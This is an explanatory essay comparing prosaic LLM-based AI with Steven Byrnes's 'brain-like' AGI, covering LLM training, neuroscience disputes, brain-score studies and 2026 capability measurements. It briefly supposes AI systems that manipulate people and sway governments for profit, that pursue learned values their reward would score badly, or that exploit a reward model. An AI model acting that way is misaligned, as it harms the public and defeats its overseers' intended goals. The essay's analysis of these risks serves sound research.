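# Should alignment research prepare for brain-like AI or for AI like today's?

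## What do "prosaic" and "brain-like" AI mean?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users want. Much of this work is aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can figure out and carry out the range of tasks that people can. Nobody knows yet how AGI will work inside, so alignment researchers have to decide early on which kind of future system to study. Most study large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots and coding agents, because they expect AGI to develop from them. A minority expects a new kind of system that learns as the brain does, mainly from reward and throughout its working life. The choice matters because researchers have limited time, and a method that aligns one kind of system might do little for the other.

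The usual word for the majority's expectation is "prosaic". In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. People would build it by taking existing machine-learning methods, adding computing power and data, and adjusting the details.

"Prosaic" describes how an AI is built, not how capable it is. Christiano was worried about superhuman systems, such as a company that runs itself with profit as its only goal. Such a company might sell cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate people and sway governments. He thought that superhuman prosaic AI would most likely come from reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher numerical reward. "Prosaic" became closely associated with LLMs only later.

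Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, uses the term "brain-like" for one of three categories of possible AGI. The other two are prosaic (similar to today's most impressive neural networks) and everything else. He has written more than anyone else about brain-like AGI, chiefly in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts published in 2022 and since revised. By his definition, an AGI is brain-like if it can do the intelligent things that people do for the same underlying reasons, because its code uses similar algorithmic ingredients. Its programmers may have taken those ingredients from neuroscience or discovered them independently.

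He doesn't expect future AI to fit neatly into one of these categories. Similarly, someone in 1870 might have guessed that people would one day fly like birds, like the airships of the time, or in some other way, and each guess would have been partly right. The Wright brothers studied large soaring birds closely but left out the flapping. They also used propellers, which airships already had, and added many ideas of their own.

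Christiano and Byrnes also use different standards for AGI. Christiano wrote about systems that can replicate human behaviour. Byrnes declines to draw an exact line, but one example he gives of what he thinks is still missing is an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and builds it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, without human intervention.

### How developers make a large language model

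Training starts with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, most of it by human authors, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that really did come next and computes the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | the text before it)

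The loss is about 0.7 if the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then moves on to the next stretch of text. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue a legal brief roughly as a lawyer would, or a forum argument roughly as an angry user would.

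A program generates text from this predictor by drawing a token from the predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. Byrnes thinks people underrate how odd this is. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, he calls it "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A person can predict that his neighbour is about to swear without swearing himself, but when a pretrained LLM predicts what a person would write, that prediction is also what the model writes.

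A pretrained model isn't yet a good assistant. When given a question, it may respond with more questions, because it has learned from texts like exam papers, where one question follows another. Developers therefore train it further, usually on sample conversations first and then with reinforcement learning.

One form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The difficulty behind it is that people often can't write down what they want from a system, although they recognise a good result when they see one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out the general remedy: learn the reward function (the rule that turns what happens into a reward number) from interaction with the user, and then train the system on that learned function. For an LLM, people typically compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward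 model, to give each answer a score r such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that a lead of two points means that people should prefer answer A about 88% of the time. The LLM then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Without it the LLM can wander off into strange text that happens to please the reward model.

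Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the model of human judgement with an automatic check. For example, an LLM attempts a programming task many times, and a program tests each solution. Training then makes the LLM more likely to produce the text of the passing attempts, including the reasoning it wrote before each solution. RLVR works when a program can check whether an answer is correct, as in much of mathematics and coding. It is less useful for tasks like writing a condolence letter, which are hard to check automatically.

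An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use what a user told it an hour ago, because that text is still part of its input, and it can keep notes in files, but the next conversation begins with the same network. Lasting change during use is called continual learning, and people do it all day.

Byrnes thinks LLMs get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, with reinforcement learning playing a minor part. Others weigh the two differently. The disagreement matters because more reinforcement learning makes an LLM somewhat more like the kind of system he studies.

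### Planning with a model of the world

This kind of system is called actor-critic model-based RL. A woman deciding whether to try a new café on her way to work uses what she knows about streets and cafés to predict the detour, the queue and the coffee. In an AI system, the world model makes these predictions. She finds the imagined morning appealing. In an AI system, that rating comes from the value function, or "critic", a learned estimate of the reward that a situation or plan will bring. The "actor" comes up with plans and carries out the one that the critic rates well. If she goes and the coffee tastes burnt, the bad taste is a low reward, which corrects the critic's estimate.

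A standard form of the correction is

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the critic's estimate for the current situation s, r is the reward that arrives, and s′ is the situation that follows. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later reward count slightly less. Suppose she rated sitting down with that coffee at 8, the coffee delivered a reward of 2, and nothing else of note followed, so V(s′) is zero. With α at 0.25, the estimate falls from 8 to 6.5, and after a few more bad cups it will be low enough that she walks past.

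The term V(s′) lets her learn before any reward comes. If she smells burnt beans at the door the next day, the critic's estimate drops immediately, and that drop lowers the estimate for setting out toward the café. Value spreads backwards from rewards to whatever tends to lead to them, so a system rewarded only for meals could come to value money or a recipe.

The world model learns from prediction errors rather than from reward. If the café turns out to close on Mondays, she corrects her picture of the neighbourhood, however pleasant or unpleasant the walk was. Her actions depend on the critic's estimate rather than on the reward itself, because she decides to go in before she gets any coffee. A system of this type can therefore pursue something that its reward function would score badly, if its value function has learned the wrong values or has not yet had the chance to learn the right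 ones.

Some existing programs work this way. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns its own model of a game and plans with it. But in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes writes that brain-like AGI would differ from every known algorithm, so he is not claiming that anyone could scale MuZero up into a brain. He writes that its safety-relevant features would have much in common with actor-critic model-based RL, and adds that the value function would have many dimensions. Such a critic gives several estimates at once (of food and of pain, say), while a textbook critic gives a single number.

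Byrnes told a reader that the most important test of whether a design is brain-like is whether it is an actor-critic model-based RL algorithm. He also warned that these algorithms are many and varied, and that he couldn't promise anything about all of them. He thinks the source of the training signal matters much more for safety than the type of neural network, since the same network could learn from labelled examples or from reward.

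By this test, prosaic and brain-like AI overlap more than the two words suggest. Christiano once described a possible AI system as a benchmark that any aligned system would have to compete with. It had a learned model that predicts the world, a reward function, and a value function and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that plan using both. The system was prosaic because developers could assemble it from methods they already knew, but it was also fairly brain-like because it planned with a world model and a critic (the value function). The categories overlap because Christiano sorted systems by how much anyone would have to invent, while Byrnes sorts them by algorithm. In today's debate, "prosaic" mostly means AI that descends from LLMs. These systems do differ from brain-like AI, because they learned first of all to imitate people, while brain-like systems learn first of all from reward.

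### The two parts of the brain

Byrnes bases his picture of brain-like AI on the claim that the human brain has a large part that learns and a smaller part that steers.

The learning part includes the cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of our complex thinking. Byrnes thinks it learns "from scratch", meaning that it produces nothing useful at first and picks up all its later abilities within one lifetime. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, similarly describes the cortex as a learning machine that starts out rather like an untrained neural network and could learn to do almost anything. The essay connects this with the observation that the cortex has a fairly simple and consistent structure throughout, although its regions end up with very different jobs.

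The claim that part of the brain learns from scratch is stronger than the familiar claim that the brain is "plastic". Plasticity only means that something in the brain changes durably under certain conditions. A video game constantly updates its count of the player's ammunition, but we wouldn't say that the game has learned to play. Byrnes accepts that the inborn part of the brain is plastic in this sense.

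That inborn part consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, deep in the brain, which evolution equipped with specific reflexes and drives. It supplies the reward signals that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes goes much further and traces every human desire, including compassion and the love of justice, directly or indirectly to this source. One of his arguments is that learning algorithms don't develop a conscience on their own. If MuZero's reward were permanently set to zero, for example, it would keep making random moves. That seems right, but it shows only that such a system needs some source of reward, not where in the brain that source is. As evidence for the location, he cites studies of rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting and sociability. He expects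 the same to hold for people. Many scientists reject the whole division, including evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think that a good deal is built into the cortex.

Evolution wrote the human reward function, but a brain-like AI's source code would have a slot for one, and programmers could put anything they liked in it. They would have less control over the rest of the AI's learning. They could choose its "childhood", as Byrnes puts it, but after its release it would keep learning from whatever it encountered in the world.

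### What the term leaves out

A brain-like AI would share only the brain's methods of learning and planning, and would start with no memories. Whole brain emulation, by contrast, would scan a particular person's brain and run a copy on a computer, with that person's memories and character. Because a brain-like AI needs only the methods, Byrnes thinks that building one takes far less knowledge than understanding the brain in full. He compares the knowledge required to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which engineers did successfully for years with only a hazy idea of how the finished network worked.

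A brain-like AI needn't run on special hardware either. The definition concerns the algorithm, which an ordinary chip may run, though some engineers build chips whose components fire in brief spikes as neurons do. Some people say that intelligence needs a body. Byrnes replies that, if so, programmers can give the AI a virtual body or a robot, and can simulate hormones too if those turn out to matter. The definition also leaves open whether such a system would be conscious, and researchers can study what it would do without settling that question.

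On Byrnes's account, an AI could think in a brain-like way without wanting what people want, because human wants come from the human reward function and programmers need not reproduce it. An AI rewarded for a company's profits might reason much as a person does while caring nothing for anyone. Byrnes calls "radically nonhuman motivations" his baseline expectation, but this depends on his view that motives come from the reward function. If the cortex itself produced some social feeling, an AI that copied the cortex closely enough might have that feeling too.

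Byrnes has devoted his career to brain-like AI because he thinks it is dangerous, though people often take him for an enthusiast. He compares his work to earthquake safety, which nobody works on out of fondness for earthquakes, rather than to rocket-engine safety, whose researchers probably love rockets. He thinks that brain-like AGI is likely to come whether or not he approves, and that it will probably kill everyone. He says readers can reject that estimate and still see the point of looking for safety problems in advance.

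Byrnes tries to write as little as possible about exactly how the cortex works, which is what most computational neuroscientists most want to discover. He hopes it will be the last thing anyone finds out about the brain, because he expects those details to help a great deal with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe.

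## Are today's AI systems already brain-like?

Some people think that AI engineers have found most of the cortex's algorithm without trying to. If so, today's systems are already brain-like, and alignment researchers don't have to choose which of two kinds of AI to prepare for. The case for this view rests partly on neuroscience and partly on experiments that use language models to predict brain activity.

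### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell argued that evolution supplies the learning machinery, the reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that people learn the rest. Evolutionary psychologists tend to hold nearly the opposite view, that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each of which evolved for a job such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Cannell took the success of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) as indirect support for his view, because there too a simple learning rule produces complicated abilities when it has enough data and computing power.

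His most striking evidence is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and worked almost as well as normal visual cortex. Similarly, some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in "visual" cortex.

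Cannell also argued from the size of the genome. Genes could specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but one visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, so the genes can do little more than describe a typical patch that is repeated.

But he granted that the same regions appear in the same places and do the same jobs across brains, and that this seems to favour inborn modules. A commenter on *The brain as a universal learning machine* added two more objections. Damage to one region can cause a very specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces, and patients often don't fully recover. The young of various mammals can also do complicated things right after birth.

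The ferret experiment weakens the argument from layout, since a region might handle vision in every brain because the nerves from the eyes lead there. A newborn foal that gets up and walks shows that evolution can build complex behaviour into a brain, but not that it builds it into the cortex. In Byrnes's division of the brain, this behaviour would belong to the inborn part. Poor recovery from brain damage is harder to explain on Cannell's view, though an adult's cortex may be too specialised to start again. The ferret experiment is also limited, because exchanging one sense for another is very different from learning language or friendship with no inborn help.

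Language has long been the best example for those who believe in inborn structure. According to *Brain-AI convergence*, a review of the field, recent computational work shows that a system can learn language functions that scientists once thought unlearnable. Children may therefore learn them too, though the work doesn't show that they do. There is a similar dispute about backpropagation, the method developers use to work out how to adjust each weight in a network. Since Francis Crick published a sceptical article in 1989, many scientists have believed that the brain's biology rules it out. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* rejects this view and cites longstanding proposals for how backpropagation could work in the brain.

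Cannell's own company claimed in *A Decade Later* (2025) that progress in AI had confirmed his view. That progress shows how far general learning methods can go, but it is weak evidence about how brains get their abilities. Even if Cannell is right about the cortex, his argument doesn't show that LLMs are especially brain-like. MuZero also began as an untrained network, so it would share learning from scratch with both LLMs and the cortex.

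### Predicting brain activity from language models

A more direct argument comes from brain recordings. Volunteers read or listen to a text while a scanner or a set of electrodes records their brain activity. Researchers run the same text through a language model and save its activations, the numbers that its layers compute along the way. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the activity at each spot in the brain from those activations, and test it on recordings they had held back. The result is often called a brain score. Some researchers report it as the correlation between predicted and actual activity, others as

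R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 would be perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

The most cited study of this kind is by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021). They tested how well 43 models predicted brain activity in three sets of recordings, according to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). In one, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. In another, five people read 52 sentences while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. GPT2-XL, an early language model, performed best, and on one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Models that were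 better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which the team took as evidence that the brain understands language by predicting.

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-2 with a simpler, static representation that gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, so "bank" gets the same numbers whether it means a riverbank or a place to keep money. GPT-2's context-dependent numbers predicted brain activity at more electrodes than the static ones did. But the static ones still did well at many electrodes, and critics later emphasized this.

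### What do the scores measure?

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed Schrimpf's recordings and found a fault in how his team had tested the models. The team had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so the third sentence of a passage might be in the test set while the second and fourth were in the training set. Brain activity drifts slowly, so neighbouring recordings look alike for reasons unrelated to language. Feghhi and colleagues built a dummy model whose only information about the text was which sentences were close together, and on the passages it predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL did.

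They then held out whole passages, which removes the problem. The passage recordings came from two experiments, with nine and six participants. GPT2-XL explained only 3.2% of the variation in the raw signal in one and 3.7% in the other (R² of 0.032 and 0.037), though much of that variation is noise. Three simple features (sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage and static word representations) together accounted for 81% of what GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 90% in the second. Adding word senses and grammatical structure raised these figures to 90% and 98%.

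In 2026 the same team published a larger analysis of 44 models. With fair test sets, GPT-style models no longer consistently beat other designs, but models that use context still predicted brain activity better than static word representations on all three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues also stress that many studies in the field avoid these mistakes. The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, had concluded that the interesting connections on these datasets came "largely" from fragile methods and overlooked confounds. The published version attributes only "some apparent alignment" to them.

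The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, reviewing that preprint in *Open reviews* (2025), called its criticism of the methods unequivocally correct but worried that people would use it to dismiss the whole field. Schrimpf's datasets were small and rather odd. Caucheteux and King, who kept neighbouring recordings together, had found the same link between next-word prediction and brain scores in about 100 people with fMRI and 95 with MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Nastase co-wrote several of the studies he defends and admits that his list of sound work reflects what he knows best, but Caucheteux and King's sample sizes are still a fair point in their favour.

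Larger samples haven't settled what the scores mean, though. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. Activations from BERT, an older language model, predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages. But the choice of layer made little difference, and context-dependent representations didn't consistently predict brain activity better than static ones. Yang and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect word meanings that models and brains both represent, rather than a shared way of computing. They gave the model only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, so they may have missed some of what context adds.

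Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter test. A model had to beat controls such as random numbers or its own activations shifted in time, and then pass several further checks. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. This is weaker evidence against brain-likeness than it seems, because failing any one check meant failing the whole test. On one of the three main datasets, even brains failed part of the test when Jia used one person's recordings in place of the model to match another person's.

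Some evidence points the other way. Parra (2026) found in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* that the correlations persist when researchers compress the activations into fewer dimensions and measure similarity in new ways. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at modelling text. These models did substantially worse on a set of over 200 language tasks than well-matched models without this handicap. So whatever the scores measure seems to be useful for language, but it might not be a method that brains and models share. Antonello and Huth suggest in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that language models fit brain data because they have discovered generally useful features of language, not because the brain also works by predicting the next word.

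On balance, language models and brains seem to represent some of the same things about a text, above all what its words mean. This is weak evidence that they work alike, because two systems can represent the same thing but work differently. The overlap is also incomplete. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, researchers looked for brain responses that language models explained poorly, and the two main themes were social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. The gap narrowed after they trained GPT-2 XL further on those themes.

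Most of these models are tiny and old by 2026 standards. Newer "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have prompted a similar argument about behaviour. De Varda and colleagues found that, across seven tasks, the length of a model's chain of thought on a problem predicts how long people take to solve it. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) replied in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that this correlation doesn't show that models and people reason in the same way. Hard problems could take longer to solve by almost any method.

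### What trains the system

Byrnes could accept these brain scores and still deny that LLMs are brain-like in the sense that matters to him. The scores come from volunteers who were reading or listening, but he cares about where a system's actions come from. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he asks why an AI would produce an output that forms part of a skilful plan. For an LLM, he thinks the answer is "99%" that a person would have produced something similar in that situation. For a brain-like AI, he thinks the answer would be that the AI wants to carry out the plan because of its current and past rewards.

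People also imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up than if someone you despise does. Admiration plays no part when a pretrained LLM continues a skateboarder's diary. Byrnes thinks this difference decides how hard a system is to align, so he expects brain-like AGI to have more in common with MuZero than with LLMs.

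MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games without being given the rules or examples of human play. Before each move, it searches through many lines of play using its learned model and value function, and picks the most promising move. It then trains on the results of the search and of the game. But its world model learns to predict only what matters for play (rewards, values and good moves), whereas a brain-like AI's world model would learn to predict what the AI will see and hear.

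Byrnes's 99% is his own rough estimate, which he illustrates with what he calls a "somewhat made-up" example. In it, an untrained LLM has perhaps a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult proof correctly. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, RLHF to 1% and RLVR to 30%. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement. He adds that RLVR uses a lot of computing power, but mostly to generate attempts, and makes relatively few changes to the weights.

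This way of counting favors pretraining, though. Many of those 47 factors of ten come from writing readable mathematics instead of gibberish, and someone who needs the proof will care more about the step from 1% to 30%. Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb may fail if RLVR grows enough, and says people should then worry more about LLMs too.

### From LLMs to MuZero by degrees

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, thinks developers could move gradually from LLMs to something like MuZero, and that this is probably how MuZero-like systems will become dominant, if they do. For instance, an LLM could propose plans and predict their results, while a separate value function, trained on reward, chose among them. Developers could then train the whole system on reward for longer and longer, until little of its behaviour came from imitation.

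Greenblatt also argues that a new approach will start out weak, so someone will have a worse MuZero-style AI before anyone has a MuZero-style AGI. A comment on Byrnes's companion post, *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, makes a similar point and adds that people may at first combine the weak version with LLMs, so that it blends into existing trends. As a precedent, Greenblatt cites AI research's move from game-playing agents like MuZero to LLMs, which happened without a huge break in measures such as benchmark scores.

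Byrnes is baffled that anyone calls that move continuous, because he considers the two kinds of system wildly different to align. Much of the disagreement is about the word "continuous", which Greenblatt uses mainly to describe how fast capabilities rise. He accepts that in practice nobody developed LLMs out of MuZero step by step, and that LLMs were just much more useful for the tasks people cared about. He also accepts that the two can be very different to align, although he thinks many alignment methods would work on both. His argument shows that the border between prosaic and brain-like AI may be blurred, but gradual changes can still add up to a very different kind of system.

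### What can a 2026 system remember and plan?

Continual learning is the property that today's LLMs most clearly lack. An agent in 2026 may work on one project for days. When its record of the work grows too long, the surrounding software replaces older parts with a summary, and the agent relies on the summary and its notes. Developers typically update the weights in batches, by training a new version and releasing it to everyone.

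People disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters. An LLM can learn a surprising amount from text alone, including the meaning of an invented word from a single definition. A note can also permanently change an agent's behaviour, though people can read and delete a note, which is hard to do with a change in the weights. Byrnes has said in passing that he doesn't believe developers can turn the later stages of LLM training into real continual learning.

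Planning is harder to judge. Byrnes once wrote that popular AI methods mostly or totally lacked several of the brain's abilities, including forming thoughts that combine immediate actions with long-term plans inside a model of the world. A reader asked whether an LLM agent that plans in writing might already do this. Byrnes deleted the passage and replied that he still believed something like it was true, but that it would take some work to pin down.

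For this reason, the planning entry for the 2026 agent in the table below is debatable, as is the share of the agent's skill that comes from reward. The last row follows Byrnes's description of a system that nobody has built.

| System | Imitation of people | Reward as the source of skill | Planning with a world model | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 chat model (pretraining, then RLHF) | Main source of skill | Minor; mostly favours some pretrained behaviours over others | Little; usually answers without working through a plan | No; uses the text of the current conversation |
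| 2026 agent trained heavily with RLVR | Starting point for everything else | Larger, but people dispute how large | Partly; works through consequences in writing | Not in the weights; relies on summaries and notes |
| MuZero | None | Main source, through play | Yes; searches ahead with a learned model | Only during training |
| Hypothetical brain-like AI | Only when it wants to imitate | Main source of what it does and wants; its world model learns from prediction errors | Yes | Yes, throughout its working life |

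## Which kind of advanced AI is more likely to come first?

Nobody has built a brain-like AI that can do general intellectual work, while LLM developers release better models every few months. LLMs will probably reach AGI first unless they run into a limit before then. If they do, the order depends on how soon someone could work out how the brain learns.

### How fast are LLMs improving?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, many of them in software, and then have AI systems attempt the same tasks. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results:

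probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. An AI with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour, but it will still fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

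METR's January 2026 table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. It also began to run out of long tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about ten weeks in a year. But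 METR had to estimate how long the longest new tasks would take people, so the newest results are less certain than the older ones.

ARC-AGI-3, a very different test, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best LLM scored 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models. Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The games are short, so this is weak evidence about projects that take years. But the games were designed to be unfamiliar, and an AI that could only repeat what people had written about similar problems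 should have done badly.

METR's new tasks also include work that no program can check, and the models did much worse on it. The models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) probably explains part of the gap, because developers can't easily apply it where success is hard to define and slow to show, such as in choosing which research direction to try next.

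In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the charts are misleading even about the kind of research tasks AI companies already give their models. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and those tend to be tidier than real work. Naam compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI manages much shorter tasks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A few months at one company is a short record, and staff may give better models messier work, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, real work is closer to what AGI would have to do, so Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use METR's horizon to predict when AGI will arrive.

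### Are LLMs speeding up AI research?

LLMs could also get further by helping to build their successors. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

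METR staff have since worked inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data about training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes their findings. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of that number. It is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause.

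Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. In informal Slack polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treats these guesses as very weak evidence, and a person who writes code 12 times faster may still spend most of the day waiting for experiments.

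Even so, the result surprised some people who had thought hard about the question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

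These results show that LLMs are becoming very useful to the people who build them, but not that the models can decide what to research, which is where METR's staff found them weakest.

### Why might LLMs fall short?

Byrnes thinks that LLMs will never reach AGI, whatever developers add to them. His test is whether an AI could found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he imagines people who were as limited as today's AI. They could do parts of the job, but another intelligent being, perhaps an angel, would have to keep assigning tasks and keeping the project on track. Byrnes would let a group of AIs work together on the test. Hardly any single person could pass it, but groups of people build companies without that kind of help.

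Byrnes's reason is that imitation quickly brings an LLM up to existing human knowledge and then leaves it with no clear way to go further. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created a sign language, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text wouldn't start producing grammar. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he adds that billions of people developed language, science and a world economy from scratch, and that billions of today's LLMs couldn't do this in thousands of years.

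This comparison seems a little unfair, since LLMs would start with most of what people have written down. The question is whether they could then keep adding to it for years without human help, as a society adds to its own knowledge.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his older arguments assumes that each token an LLM writes has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can't recover afterwards. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is then

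(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error, an answer of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance of being right. The arithmetic is correct, but a 2026 coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the mistake. LeCun's other main argument has held up better. He thinks a system needs to learn how the physical world works mostly by watching it, as babies do, because text leaves so much out.

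Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs don't have goals. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a model trained to predict what people say doesn't learn what happens when it acts, so it can't find out that it was wrong. He thinks an intelligent system has to keep learning from the results of its own actions for as long as it runs. RLVR partly meets this objection, because the model learns from results such as whether a program it wrote passes a test, but this learning still stops when developers release the model.

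Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less pessimistic about the method. In another interview with Patel in 2025, he said that AGI was about a decade away because agents still lacked several human abilities, including continual learning. He considers these problems difficult but solvable. His estimate is therefore more about how long progress will take than about a limit on what the method can achieve, and it is compatible with AGI being developed from LLMs.

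### Which sceptical claims have failed?

The claim that LLMs would soon plateau was wrong. Byrnes used to make it, but he withdrew the word "plateau" in a February 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He said a plateau would mean that LLMs no longer improved in any respect, and even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He admitted that, if forced to guess, he would have underestimated what LLMs can now do.

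LeCun made a more specific prediction in 2022, when he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text wouldn't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. LLMs could answer questions like that within about a year. His argument from accumulating errors also looks weak, since agents now finish tasks that take far more than 5,000 tokens.

Byrnes now claims that LLMs will never match the brain in certain respects. He thinks they struggle more the further a task is from their training data. Liron replied that this weakness no longer seems to limit them much, because a model that can write almost any program can do a great deal without being original. Byrnes answered that the training data is so vast that most programming resembles something in it.

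That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because whenever an LLM succeeds at something, a sceptic can say that the task wasn't very novel. ARC-AGI-3 counts somewhat against Byrnes because its games are new to the model, although developers may have trained their models on many similar ones. The company test is better, because everyone can agree on what would count as passing. Byrnes says that today's LLMs fall "comically short" of it, and nobody has shown otherwise. But a full attempt would take years, so a model released last month can't have failed it yet.

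Sutton's objection hasn't been properly tested either. LLMs have come much further without continual learning than the objection would suggest, but nobody knows whether notes and summaries can replace learning on a job that lasts for years. Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs until about 2035, so it's too early to judge.

### Could anyone work out the brain's algorithm?

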